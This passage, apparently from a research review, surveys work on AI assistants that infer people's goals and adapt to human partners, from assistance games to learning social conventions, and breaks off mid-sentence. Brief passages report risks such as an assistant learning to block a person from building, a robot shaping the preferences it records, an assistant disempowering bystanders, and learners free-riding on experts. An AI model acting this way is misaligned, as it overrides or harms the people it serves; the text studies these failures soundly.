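If the robot has confidence p in its guess, acting at once is worth 18p − 8, which is better than waiting only when p is above 17/18, or about 94%. More generally, if the right help is worth G, waiting reduces that value by c, and the wrong help does harm L, the threshold is 1 − c/(G + L). The robot therefore has to be surer when a mistake would do more harm. Asking the person can provide the same information as waiting, but it interrupts them.

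Watching is less useful when the person's next move is a less reliable sign of their goal. If the move points to the right goal only 80% of the time, the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 5.4. That is still better than 2.8, but the threshold for acting falls to about 74%. With many possible goals, even the most likely one may have a probability below 44%, which makes helping with it worse than doing nothing.

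Some recent household robots can therefore explicitly choose to do nothing. The desk robot in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) can choose not to take on a task, and it may not move anything the person is holding. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) follows a stricter rule. It stays silent even when someone is wrong about where an apple is, and fetches the apple only once the mistake stops that person from finding it.

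### AssistanceZero: learning to help build a house

With two possible goals, the calculation can be done by hand, but exact solutions are impractical in large games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. They give efficient algorithms that approach about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible joint reward, and prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

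In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) looked for an approximate solution that works in practice. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person has a house plan that the assistant can't see. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed. The assistant placed most of its blocks incorrectly early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with changes to the reward and an extra training signal, it built only 7% of the house.

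AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network has four outputs: a probability for each possible action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of which block belongs in each position, and a prediction of the person's next action. A tree search uses these outputs to try out sequences of moves before choosing one, and the network then learns from the search and from how the game turned out. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and it did equally well without the search after training.

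The choice of simulated person also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. Models trained purely to maximise reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas people finished 25%. Cloned models predicted individual actions well but finished at most 10%. The researchers chose a model that combines cloning with tree search, which finished 26%.

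They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper. Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human, in varying order.

| Assistant | Share of house it built, with simulated person | Simulated person's building actions | Helpfulness rated by people, out of 5 |
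|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections: when someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others. But the imitator learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, so more recordings might narrow the gap. The plan also never changed, and a wrong block took one action to remove, which made early guesses much less risky than they would be with a patient's medicine.

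### CHAIC: partners with physical limits

To help someone, a robot needs to know what they can do alone as well as what they want. A wheelchair user, for example, may need a couch moved out of the way more than help with the task itself. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulated test of this, called CHAIC, in which the helper has to work out both the goal and the partner's limits from its own camera images.

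Four of the simulated partners have limits. A child can reach up to 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user can't get past obstacles or reach the floor, a frail person has a sixth of normal strength, and a cyclist has to park a bike before picking anything up. Partners sometimes succeed at actions beyond their limits, but the further an action exceeds the limit, the less likely it is to succeed. The helper can therefore learn from failed attempts.

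In each task, the pair carries objects to a destination. The scores are the fraction of wanted objects delivered:

| Task | Partner | Alone | Rule-based helper | Language-model helper | Informed helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | No limits | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Objects placed high | Child | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Containers placed high | Child | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
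| High destination | Child | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Objects on the floor | Wheelchair user | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Obstacles between rooms | Wheelchair user | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | Cyclist with a child | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Moving furniture | Frail person | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The informed helper follows the same rules as the rule-based one, but it knows the goal, recognises every object and can see the team's progress. The difference between those two columns therefore measures how much missing information hurts performance, although it doesn't separate the effect of misjudged goals from that of poor vision.

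The language-model helper combined GPT-4 with a model that recognises the partner's actions. Its higher scores don't always mean it understood the goal. In the task without constraints, the partner wanted only 25% of the objects it delivered, compared with 24% for a helper that chose its plans at random. It seems to have scored higher, 0.65 to 0.52, mainly because it carried more objects. In the shopping task, where it had its clearest lead over the rule-based helper, the partner wanted 74% of the objects it delivered.

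Some helpers misjudged what kind of help was needed. In the obstacle task, the two helpers based on GPT models often carried objects while the wheelchair user remained stuck. One that used camera images directly kept following its partner and sometimes blocked the way. With a high destination, it scored 0.26, slightly worse than no helper. The tests date from mid-2024, so newer models may do better. All the partners follow hand-written rules, and none is a real person with a disability.

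### Inferring goals in homes and care

Home robots can also learn from routines. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, show why testing them on recordings is misleading. When a robot puts a cereal bowl in the wrong place, the user may move it back, and the next situation no longer matches the recording. Two earlier methods had accuracy scores (F1) of 0.63 and 0.68 on recorded routines, but only 0.22 and 0.002 with a simulated user who reacted to the robot.

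Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, groups movements of objects into goals such as a cereal breakfast. It learns the usual steps and times for each goal, tracks which goals are under way, and predicts which will come next. After the user rejects a placement, GAP doesn't try it again for a while. GAP saved a net 17.7% of the user's actions and disrupted another 11.7%. A robot that knew the user's next moves saved 44.4%. Asking a language model directly what to move added about 1.7 actions for every one the user would have taken without a robot. The user was a language model, so whether real households would benefit is an open question.

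*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for helping people steer a robot arm with a joystick. It uses a *particle filter*, which keeps a set of weighted guesses about the person's goal. A language model proposes new guesses as the scene changes, and the person's joystick movements raise or lower their weights. If no guess fits, the robot returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 participants, people spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with earlier kinds of shared control.

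*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested goal inference on recordings of an arm making tea and fetching medicine. Over 20 steps, its method confidently inferred the goal after an average of 3.7 seconds, with 49.6 seconds left before the first grasp. That would leave time to help, but the method was tested only on replayed recordings.

A further difficulty is that household recordings rarely say what the person wanted. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model without such labels. The model proposes several goals mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ and earns

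Σ qᵢ log[ P(actions | mᵢ) P(mᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first sum rewards plausible goals that explain what the person did. The second is the entropy of the guesses, which discourages settling on one goal too soon.

### Wrong assumptions about how people act

All of these methods rely on assumptions about how people with a particular goal behave. Suppose the kitchen robot assumes that only 5% of people who want medicine take a mug, when the true figure is 60%. It then calculates a 95% chance that the person wants tea and acts at once. The real chance of tea is 60%, so the robot earns 2.8 on average when it could have earned 9.

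Methods for inferring a person's goal often assume that people choose well apart from random slips. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that when people have systematic biases, this assumption can make inference so poor that the robot would do better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial belief. Modelling just the type of bias correctly helped considerably. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, lead to a large error in the inferred goal. But in its experiments, estimates of the goal improved steadily as the model came closer to real behaviour. The AssistanceZero results fit that pattern, since the assistants trained with simulated people who only maximised reward did worst.

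### Help that removes the choice

A robot can infer a goal correctly and still leave the person with less say. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself, but warned that it might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. A subtler problem could arise with routines, because GAP treats a placement as accepted if the user continues from it, and someone may eat cereal only because the robot has already put the bowl out. The robot would then record a preference that it had helped to create.

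One remedy is to let the person choose. In *PARAssist* (2026), the robot suggests several tasks based on an ambiguous request and the user's recent behaviour, and the user picks one.

Another approach is to protect the person's options without guessing the goal. *Empowerment* measures how much someone's actions influence what happens next, calculated as the mutual information between those actions and later states. Someone locked in a room has more empowerment with a key than without one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds on this measure because people's goals change and may be impossible to identify from behaviour. But a robot that only keeps options open has no particular reason to help with a specific task, such as putting the kettle on.

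### Several people with different goals

Helping one person can also reduce someone else's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes on a small grid. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. The figure was highest when the assistant inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander, and lowest when it had the same abilities but maximised the user's empowerment instead. These reductions were measured against an assistant that moved at random, so they include failures to help, such as leaving a bystander trapped behind a box.

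To fix this, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the empowerment of both people. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less.

If the robot serves everyone, people may have a reason to mislead it. Two nurses who both need the supply cart might each exaggerate how urgent their request is. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility results from voting theory apply to such games. They propose learning preferences from choices that affect people's own payoffs, because exaggerating can then lower a person's own payoff. Even if every request is honest, the hospital would have to decide how much each person's needs count before the cart could add up their payoffs.

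## Adapting to each other during the work

Two cooks can want to make the same soup but work differently. One keeps fetching onions, while the other prefers to carry dishes and serve. An agent that knows its partner's goal therefore still has to learn, during the game, how the partner works. Meanwhile, the partner is learning how the agent works and may change too.

### Keeping a belief about the partner

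Suppose an agent knows two types of cook. At each choice, type one fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and type two with probability 0.3. The agent starts with an even belief, 50% for each. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule after every action, just as the kitchen robot did with its belief about tea and medicine. If the partner fetches two onions,

P(type one) = (0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.64 / 0.73 ≈ 88%.

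A third onion raises the belief to 95%, so the agent can leave the onions to its partner and fetch a dish. If the third action is something else, the belief falls to 67%, and the agent may do better to watch a little longer.

This calculation assumes that the partner's type never changes. After ten onions in a row, the odds on type one are about 18,000 to 1. If the partner then switches to serving, the agent must observe eight actions in a row without an onion before it calculates that type two is more likely. Until then, both cooks carry dishes and the pots stay empty.

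A method called *fixed share* avoids this by discounting old evidence. After each update, the agent takes a fraction α of its total belief and spreads it evenly over all K types:

b_k ← (1 − α) b_k + α/K.

This amounts to assuming that, at every step, the partner has a probability α of picking a type afresh. With α = 0.1, ten onions in a row raise the agent's belief that the partner is type one to only 92%, and two actions without an onion then cut it to 46%. The agent will therefore sometimes doubt a partner who hasn't changed, since a steady type-one cook has a 4% chance of skipping the onions on both of two given actions. The best α depends on how often people change type, which the builder has to measure or guess.

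### TALENTS

Nobody gives a real agent a list of types with their probabilities. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, a method that learns such a list from the play of simulated partners:

1. The builder fits a generative partner model, as in GAMMA. Its decoder predicts a player's next few actions from the current view of the kitchen and z, the numbers that represent the player's style.
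2. A clustering algorithm groups similar values of z. Each cluster counts as one strategy.
3. The agent practises with partners that the decoder generates from one cluster at a time. It receives the cluster's label and learns which of its own actions to favour with that kind of partner.
4. With a new partner, the agent compares each cluster's predictions with what the partner actually does, updates its belief, and plays its response to the leading cluster.

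The update in the last step is

w_c ← w_c · exp(−η ℓ_c), where ℓ_c = −log p(a | z_c, o).

w_c is the weight on cluster c, and p(a | z_c, o) is the probability that the cluster gave to the partner's action a, given the observation o. With η = 1 the exponential is simply that probability, so the formula is Bayes' rule again. A smaller η makes each action count for less. The agent then rescales the weights and applies fixed share. Because it responds only to the leading cluster, it behaves the same way when it is 51% sure as when it is 99% sure.

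Fixed share has a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the partner uses m strategies in sequence, out of N that the agent knows. With a well-chosen α, the agent's extra prediction loss over T steps, compared with knowing the sequence in advance, grows no faster than √(T(m ln N + m ln(T/m))). If the partner rarely changes strategy, the extra loss per step shrinks as the game goes on. But the guarantee covers only prediction, and an agent can predict its partner well without having a good response.

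To test the discounting, the researchers replaced the simulated partner halfway through a game with one that had different habits. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same method, reports that a version without fixed share kept relying on its estimate of the first partner and earned less in the second half.

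With unfamiliar simulated partners, TALENTS scored higher than GAMMA and a single best-response agent in three of four kitchens. It scored lower than the best-response agent in the fourth, Forced Coordination, where weak practice partners had given it little reward to learn from. The size of its lead in the other kitchens is hard to judge because the best-response agent's scores vary widely. In the ring-shaped kitchen, that agent averaged 90 points in the shorter paper and between 289 and 640 in the full one, depending on its training partners.

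The researchers also recruited 119 people online, who played one four-minute game with each of the three agents. The game had two recipes, order timers and bonuses for quick deliveries, and the researchers slowed the agents to human speed. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents (p < .05). People rated it more fluent and more trustworthy than the best-response agent, but not significantly more so than GAMMA. The reported tests show no significant advantage for TALENTS in workload, coordination or satisfaction. The tests' degrees of freedom imply that about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings remained after the researchers removed inactive players and careless survey answers.

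This is good evidence that the whole method works with people in this game. It is weaker evidence that updating beliefs during play helps, because nobody played with the version that lacked fixed share. TALENTS might have won only because it had better training partners.

### Choosing among specialists

An agent that trains with many partners may never learn to tell them apart. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and either player can pass for 0. There are 24 ways to match four letters to four numbers, and Alice's code depends on which partner she trained with.

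A blind guess is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average, so early in training Bob does better by always passing. But Bob sees the number after each of the game's 16 rounds, and could soon work out the code by keeping track. As the pool of Alices grew, a single agent trained with all of them fell behind one that chose among specialists.

Ni and colleagues build the specialists by first grouping simulated partners according to how well they play with each other's companions:

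s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

In the two-option game, two pairs that both choose A have a similarity of 2/2 = 1, while a pair that chooses A and a pair that chooses B have a similarity of 0/2 = 0. The builder then trains one specialist agent for each group.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others intend or believe. Here, neural networks provide it by predicting which of 44 things the partner means to do next, such as taking an onion from the pile. A general network learns from all the partners, and a separate network learns from each group. During a game, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have stayed closest to those of the general network.

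In tests without human participants, this agent played with ten unfamiliar simulated partners. It matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when players could see only part of the kitchen. Better recognition of the partner may not fully explain these results, because a rival agent that updates a Bayesian belief about its partner chose the same action as the partner's original companion more often but earned less on average.

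### Starting with a memory of earlier teams

All these methods need some evidence before they can adapt, and Ni and colleagues' agent picks its first specialist at random. In *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026) instead gave a simulated robot one pattern of behaviour from earlier teams. In their game, a person and a robot clear rubble from a buried victim. Only the robot can lift large rocks, but the person is better at predicting rock falls.

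Participants in earlier studies had written down 209 patterns they noticed in their own teamwork. Kim and colleagues sorted these into five clusters with the help of a neural network. They chose a cluster with simple patterns and a 42% success rate, and loaded the pattern nearest its centre into the robot's memory. In this pattern, the robot picks up a large rock from the top of the pile and drops it at the right side of the field.

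Twenty students then played eight rounds each. The comparison comes from an earlier study without the stored pattern:

| Round | Rescues without memory | Rescues with memory | Victim harm without | Victim harm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 55% | 733 | 160 |
| 2 | 29% | 65% | 324 | 255 |
| 3 | 52% | 75% | 257 | 465 |
| 4 | 48% | 75% | 286 | 160 |
| 5 | 24% | 30% | 457 | 470 |
| 6 | 5% | 15% | 476 | 520 |
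| 7 | 24% | 5% | 310 | 880 |
| 8 | 25% | 10% | 535 | 1,190 |
| All | 25.7% | 41.3% | 422 | 513 |

Average time fell by 283 seconds, probably in part because more teams finished. Every team without the memory failed in round one, and each used 3,000 seconds.

The gain was largest in the first round, before people knew the game. The later rounds added a brown rock that could make rescue impossible if someone put it in the wrong place, and the stored pattern didn't cover it. In rounds 7 and 8, the robot with the memory rescued fewer victims and harmed them far more. Kim and colleagues suspect that lifting heavy rocks caused falls. An operator could read the pattern and switch it off, which would be much harder with a behavior learned by a neural network.

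The same 20 people supplied all 160 rounds, so the rounds aren't independent, and Kim and colleagues don't claim a formal test. They also didn't try a random pattern or one chosen by an expert. The pattern they used contains no human action. It may have helped because it was sound advice about rocks, in which case a programmer could have supplied it without any memory of teamwork.

### Training the person

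A person working with an agent that can't adapt has to adapt to it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration in which a person tried to pass onions across the counter to one of Carroll and colleagues' published agents. The agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. When the person gave up on passing and walked the agent's preferred circuit, the team scored 40.

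An organisation could prepare people for such partners. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies in which some players received early guidance on how to use an AI partner and others learned at their own pace. The guided players worked with the AI much more, but they didn't do better at the task. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training in an unfamiliar logistics game. Guidance again led to more robust teamwork, and this time the guided teams also tended to score higher.

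The timing of the help may explain why more teamwork doesn't always raise the score. Lange and colleagues found that using the agent made the most difference when the stakes were highest. Because this finding came from a post hoc analysis, it needs a new experiment that teaches people when to call on the agent and measures whether the training helps. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in March 2026, addresses the broader question of whether people can efficiently learn the skills of teamwork with agents.

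Practice alone may not prepare people to work with a new partner. In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024) used a version of Overcooked in which a waiter knows what customers want and a chef knows what is in stock. Trainee waiters practised with a human chef, a chef that imitated people, a scripted chef, or nobody. When they then worked with a new human chef, how they had practised made no significant difference. Since even practice with a human had no clear benefit over no practice, the experiment is weak evidence about whether agents are worse trainers. Participants rated both artificial chefs below human ones, although the two artificial chefs differed considerably in performance.

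### Letting people edit the agent

Paleja and colleagues also let people change the agent between games. They trained an agent whose policy was a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, the agent might fetch a dish or an onion depending on whether the pot is full. On a screen, users could add or remove questions, change the actions, and adjust how likely each action was.

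Fifty people, ten in each of five conditions, played four games in each of two kitchens. One group edited the tree. The second group's agent retrained itself for five minutes on recent play and then displayed its new tree. A third group could look at a fixed tree, and a fourth played with the same tree without seeing it. The fifth group played with a neural network trained by fictitious co-play, which nobody could read or edit.

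In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who edited the tree improved over the four games (p < .01), and their best scores beat those of the other three tree groups. Teams with the self-retraining agent also improved, but their scores stayed lower from game to game. Seeing the tree without being able to change it brought no measurable benefit, so a readable policy seems to help mainly when people can also edit it.

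In the kitchen where cooperation was required, no group improved significantly and the network beat every version of the tree. The network started with an advantage, since it had also scored much higher in simulation. In the optional kitchen, its lead over the edited trees was not significant, but with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. All five groups scored well below the 408 points that two simple scripted cooks earned by passing each other ingredients for mixed soups.

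Editing also suits some people better than others. Participants who already knew decision trees improved more, and ratings of the editing screen ranged from good to poor. A hospital could let one trained nurse edit a supply cart's rules, but then the other nurses would have to adapt to that person's choices.

### When both sides keep changing

If a person and an agent both adapt, they can repeatedly fail to coordinate. In the two-option game, suppose the person has just chosen A and the agent B. If each switches to the other's last choice, they mismatch again, and they will keep mismatching as long as both follow this rule. If each switches with a probability of one half, there is a 50% chance in each round that exactly one of them switches, so they take two more rounds on average to match. If the agent keeps its choice and the person switches, they match in the next round.

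The same thing could happen more slowly with a hospital cart. A nurse who finds that the cart arrives late starts requesting supplies early. The cart's software learns that early requests aren't urgent and serves them last, so the nurse asks even earlier. The delays get longer even though each side has adapted sensibly to the other's recent behaviour.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, train an agent to expect a partner who adapts. They cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, so they assume a particular order of adaptation:

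- Level 0 consists of fixed, hand-designed policies. Each follows its own plan and takes no account of its partner.
- Level 1 trains with frozen level-0 partners and learns to adjust to whichever one it meets.
- Level 2 trains with frozen level-1 partners. It learns how its own actions change what an adaptive partner does, and this is the agent that meets people.

Freezing each level stops the two sides from inventing a private code. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code arises at any level if the level-0 policies contain none and if, at every level, some policy can do as well as possible with every partner in the pool. Agents that trained together without freezing succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 19% of games with unfamiliar ones.

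The experiments use a kitchen with three possible salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each cook. The cooks can't talk, so they have to settle on a salad through their actions. Level-1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a salad after their partner in about 86% of games. If both agents wait, they make no progress. Level-2 agents learned to commit first, and did so in about 80% of games, compared with 23% to 46% for rival methods.

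When some partners could make only certain salads, the level-2 agent picked up one ingredient and waited for a reaction. If the partner couldn't use it, the agent switched to a suitable salad in 61% of games. Even then, only 21% of those games succeeded, so a wrong first guess was still hard to recover from.

Nested training raised success with unfamiliar adaptive partners by 19 to 57 percentage points for all six network designs the researchers tried. A competing design scored highest, at 92%, while Biswas and colleagues' own reached 82%, which suggests that the training order matters more than the network. However, the test favoured nested training because the test partners were level-1 agents, the kind only nested agents had practised with.

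A test with 25 people provides more independent evidence. They completed 79.6% of games with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE, the strongest alternative (p = .024). With the nested agent, success also rose more over each series of five games (p = .008), and people felt less time pressure and rated the agent more adaptive. But an agent that commits early is also easy to follow, so success could have risen because the agent was learning about the person, because the person was learning about the agent, or both.

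Going first has a drawback when people have strong preferences. An agent that always picks the salad will reach agreement quickly, but perhaps on the salad its partner likes least. The three salads in this experiment were equally valuable, so this drawback could not affect the score.

### How much longer studies have shown

Researchers use *co-learning* to mean that both partners improve together over repeated work. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed 77 reports in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* and found that many authors use the term interchangeably with co-adaptation. In one definition they cite, co-adaptation is only the first step, in which partners adjust to the task and each other. The partners then keep what works by communicating about it. The participants who wrote down patterns in the rescue game were doing this second step.

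The reviewed studies have settings ranging from virtual restaurants to an air cargo business, and their sample sizes include 7, 18 and 170. Kumar and colleagues recorded each study's aim, setting, theories and number of participants, but did not set out to record how long the partners worked together.

Even the longer experiments described here consisted of only a few games in one session. Paleja and colleagues' sessions lasted about 71 minutes on average, and they call for studies with more games because teams may get worse before they get better. They saw a dip and recovery among people who edited the tree in the required-cooperation kitchen, but the change over the four games wasn't significant. Kim and colleagues' comparison group improved more clearly, from no rescues in round one to 52% in round three, without any stored pattern. Participants in that game could both learn the task and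 record new patterns for the robot, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to the participants or the robot.

None of these results show whether the gains last until the next week, or what happens when a team member leaves. Researchers could test this by splitting up experienced teams. Some people would continue with the agent they know, some would start again with a fresh copy, and some newcomers would inherit an agent that had adapted to somebody else. If the people with a fresh copy kept their advantage, they had done most of the learning. The newcomers' results matter most for a hospital, where the cart stays on the ward and the nurses change every shift.

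## Learning social norms and conventions

The nurses on a ward change every shift, but many of the ward's habits stay the same. A robotic supply cart that adapted to each nurse separately would keep relearning rules that everyone shares. Some of these rules are *conventions*, such as which side of the corridor to use. Others are *norms*, which members of a group expect one another to follow even when breaking them would be quicker.

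Suppose the cart is taking dressings to a bay where a doctor is talking to a patient's family behind a closed curtain. Staff on this ward wait outside closed curtains unless the nurse in charge tells them to go in. The right action depends on this local custom, on the role of the person who asked for the dressings, and on relatives who never use the cart, none of which a reward for fast delivery takes into account.

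Suppose two warehouses each have an aisle too narrow for two people to pass. In one, whoever is carrying a load goes first. In the other, whoever entered the aisle first has priority, except that experienced pickers give way to new colleagues. Both rules prevent jams, but a robot that moves between the warehouses and keeps following its old rule will push in front of people who expect it to wait.

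*Shared worlds, shared minds* argues that agents should learn social norms and conventions together with people, as pupils and team players do, rather than only from records of human behaviour or entirely on their own. The basic experiments on how to do this date from 2018 to 2022. Their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but their designs still show what agents can and can't learn from a group with each method.

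### Adding a few observations to self-play

Self-play finds conventions, but it can't tell which one a particular group uses. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a small set of recorded actions from the group. During training, each simulated player i maximises

J_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ log π_i(a | s), summed over the recorded pairs (s, a) in D_i.

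J_i is the player's expected return in the simulator when the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ. D_i contains the recorded actions for that player's position, and the sum is the same log-likelihood that behaviour cloning uses. The weight λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how strongly the recordings influence the learned policy.

One of the test games shows why a few recordings can be enough. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. If each landmark has a different symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. A recorded message about the red landmark narrows these to 342, a second about the blue landmark narrows them to 18, and a third about the green landmark leaves one.

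The listener can learn everything else, such as how to reach a landmark, by self-play. With fewer than 1,024 observations, listeners trained only by imitation did too badly to appear on the paper's chart.

In a traffic game, ten agents drove to goals on a grid and lost 5 points for each collision. Some training runs ended with everyone driving on the left and others with everyone on the right. A new agent joining nine drivers from an existing group could learn the correct side from 20 observations (two for each position).

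Observations can also lead an agent to a convention that self-play hardly ever finds. In a hunting game, a plant is worth 1 point to whoever steps on it, and a stag is worth 5 to each player if both step on it together. Hunting the stag alone earns nothing, so agents that learn by self-play give up on it early. No self-play run learned to hunt the stag, but agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often did.

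Lerer and Peysakhovich explain this with the *basin of attraction* of a convention, the set of starting points from which training reaches that convention. They prove that starting from observed actions never shrinks the basin of the observed convention, and that some observations enlarge it. The proof covers a simplified form of learning in games where following a convention yields more reward the more closely the partner follows it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) relies on the same idea.

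The recordings in all three games came from other trained agents, so these experiments don't test whether the method works with human conventions. The method also assumes that the convention is stable and that everyone's interests agree. Another important limit on the ward is that the observations only select among conventions the simulator already rewards, and waiting outside a curtain only delays the cart. Unless the builder included the family's privacy in the reward, self-play would steer the cart away from waiting in situations the recordings don't cover.

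### Imitating people in shared virtual rooms

Nobody can write a reward function for most of what people do together in a room, so Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) relied on imitation in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. At DeepMind, they built a virtual house in which two people controlled robot avatars. One person, the setter, received a prompt, such as to ask whether an object exists, and turned it into a request for the other, the solver, to carry out. The recordings total almost three years of play and contain about 779,000 different instructions.

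The agent, called MIA, learned by cloning the solvers' actions. It also learned to judge whether an image and a sentence came from the same recording, which improved its behaviour further. People then took the setter's role, with MIA as the solver, and judged whether each interaction had succeeded. Just over 70% did, about three quarters of the rate that human solvers achieved. (The paper's abstract gives 75% as the success rate itself.)

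MIA needed little extra data to learn new behaviors. It could not follow an instruction to clear a table or shelf until the researchers added about an hour of human demonstrations, which brought its performance close to its best. It learned to deal with a new object, a drum, from less than 12 hours of recordings. A developer might be able to teach a local custom in the same way.

However, the ratings covered only whether the agent had done what the setter asked. There were no bystanders in the house, and the testers did not try to provoke bad behaviour. The study is good evidence that imitation can teach an agent what people mean by a request, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent also learns their social norms.

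Copying recorded actions also gives the agent no practice with a partner who reacts. In the team's earlier paper, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a second learned agent played the human's part, and the team reported better behaviour than from copying alone. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) cites the 2021 work and, as its title indicates, aims for agents that work in many settings rather than one house.

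### Watching people who know the way

A robot that has learned the habits of one warehouse from recordings needs new recordings for the next. It might instead learn the more general skill of watching whoever is already there. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) studied this skill in a grid game without people. Agents earn a point for visiting three identical tiles in a hidden order and lose 1.5 for a wrong tile. Some agents on the grid are already skilled, but no agent is rewarded for teaching or copying. Agents turn from red to blue as they score, so a newcomer can see which ones are doing well.

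Newcomers with a standard learning method ignored the experts and stopped after the first tile, which always earns a point. Ndousse and colleagues explain the difficulty with the update that such methods use:

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ, summed over the steps t.

Rₜ is the reward the learner collects after step t. If the learner collects no reward, every term is zero, and it learns nothing from watching an expert open a door. The remedy is to train the learner to also predict what it will see next, as the CECP agent does in Overcooked. An expert's surprising move then produces a prediction error, which changes the network even when the learner gets no reward.

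In most training runs with this addition, the learners eventually beat the experts. They waited while an expert incurred the penalties for finding the order, then followed, which is efficient but unfair to the expert. A warehouse robot that learned this strategy might wait for a picker to find out whether an aisle was blocked. Learners that always trained with experts also became poor at exploring alone. Switching to a mix of 75% solo games and 25% shared ones prevented this.

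In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) moved the game into three dimensions, with hills and obstacles. The expert disappears partway through some training games, so the agent has to remember what it saw. Training also includes a task that directs the agent's attention to the expert, and worlds that change as the agent improves.

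The team's test comes from research on animal imitation. Every hidden order earns the same reward forwards and backwards, and the expert demonstrates only one direction. With five goals, a random order is correct in 2 cases out of 24. An agent that only explored well would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. The trained agent consistently took that direction, which is strong evidence that it learned from the expert, including when the expert was a replay of a person's movements. Since either direction earned the same reward, the test doesn't show that the agent can fit in with people who are still moving around it.

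### Learning from replies

An agent can also learn from how people respond to it. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, tested this on Instagram for eight months. Their agent posted questions under strangers' photographs to improve an image-recognition model. Its reward was

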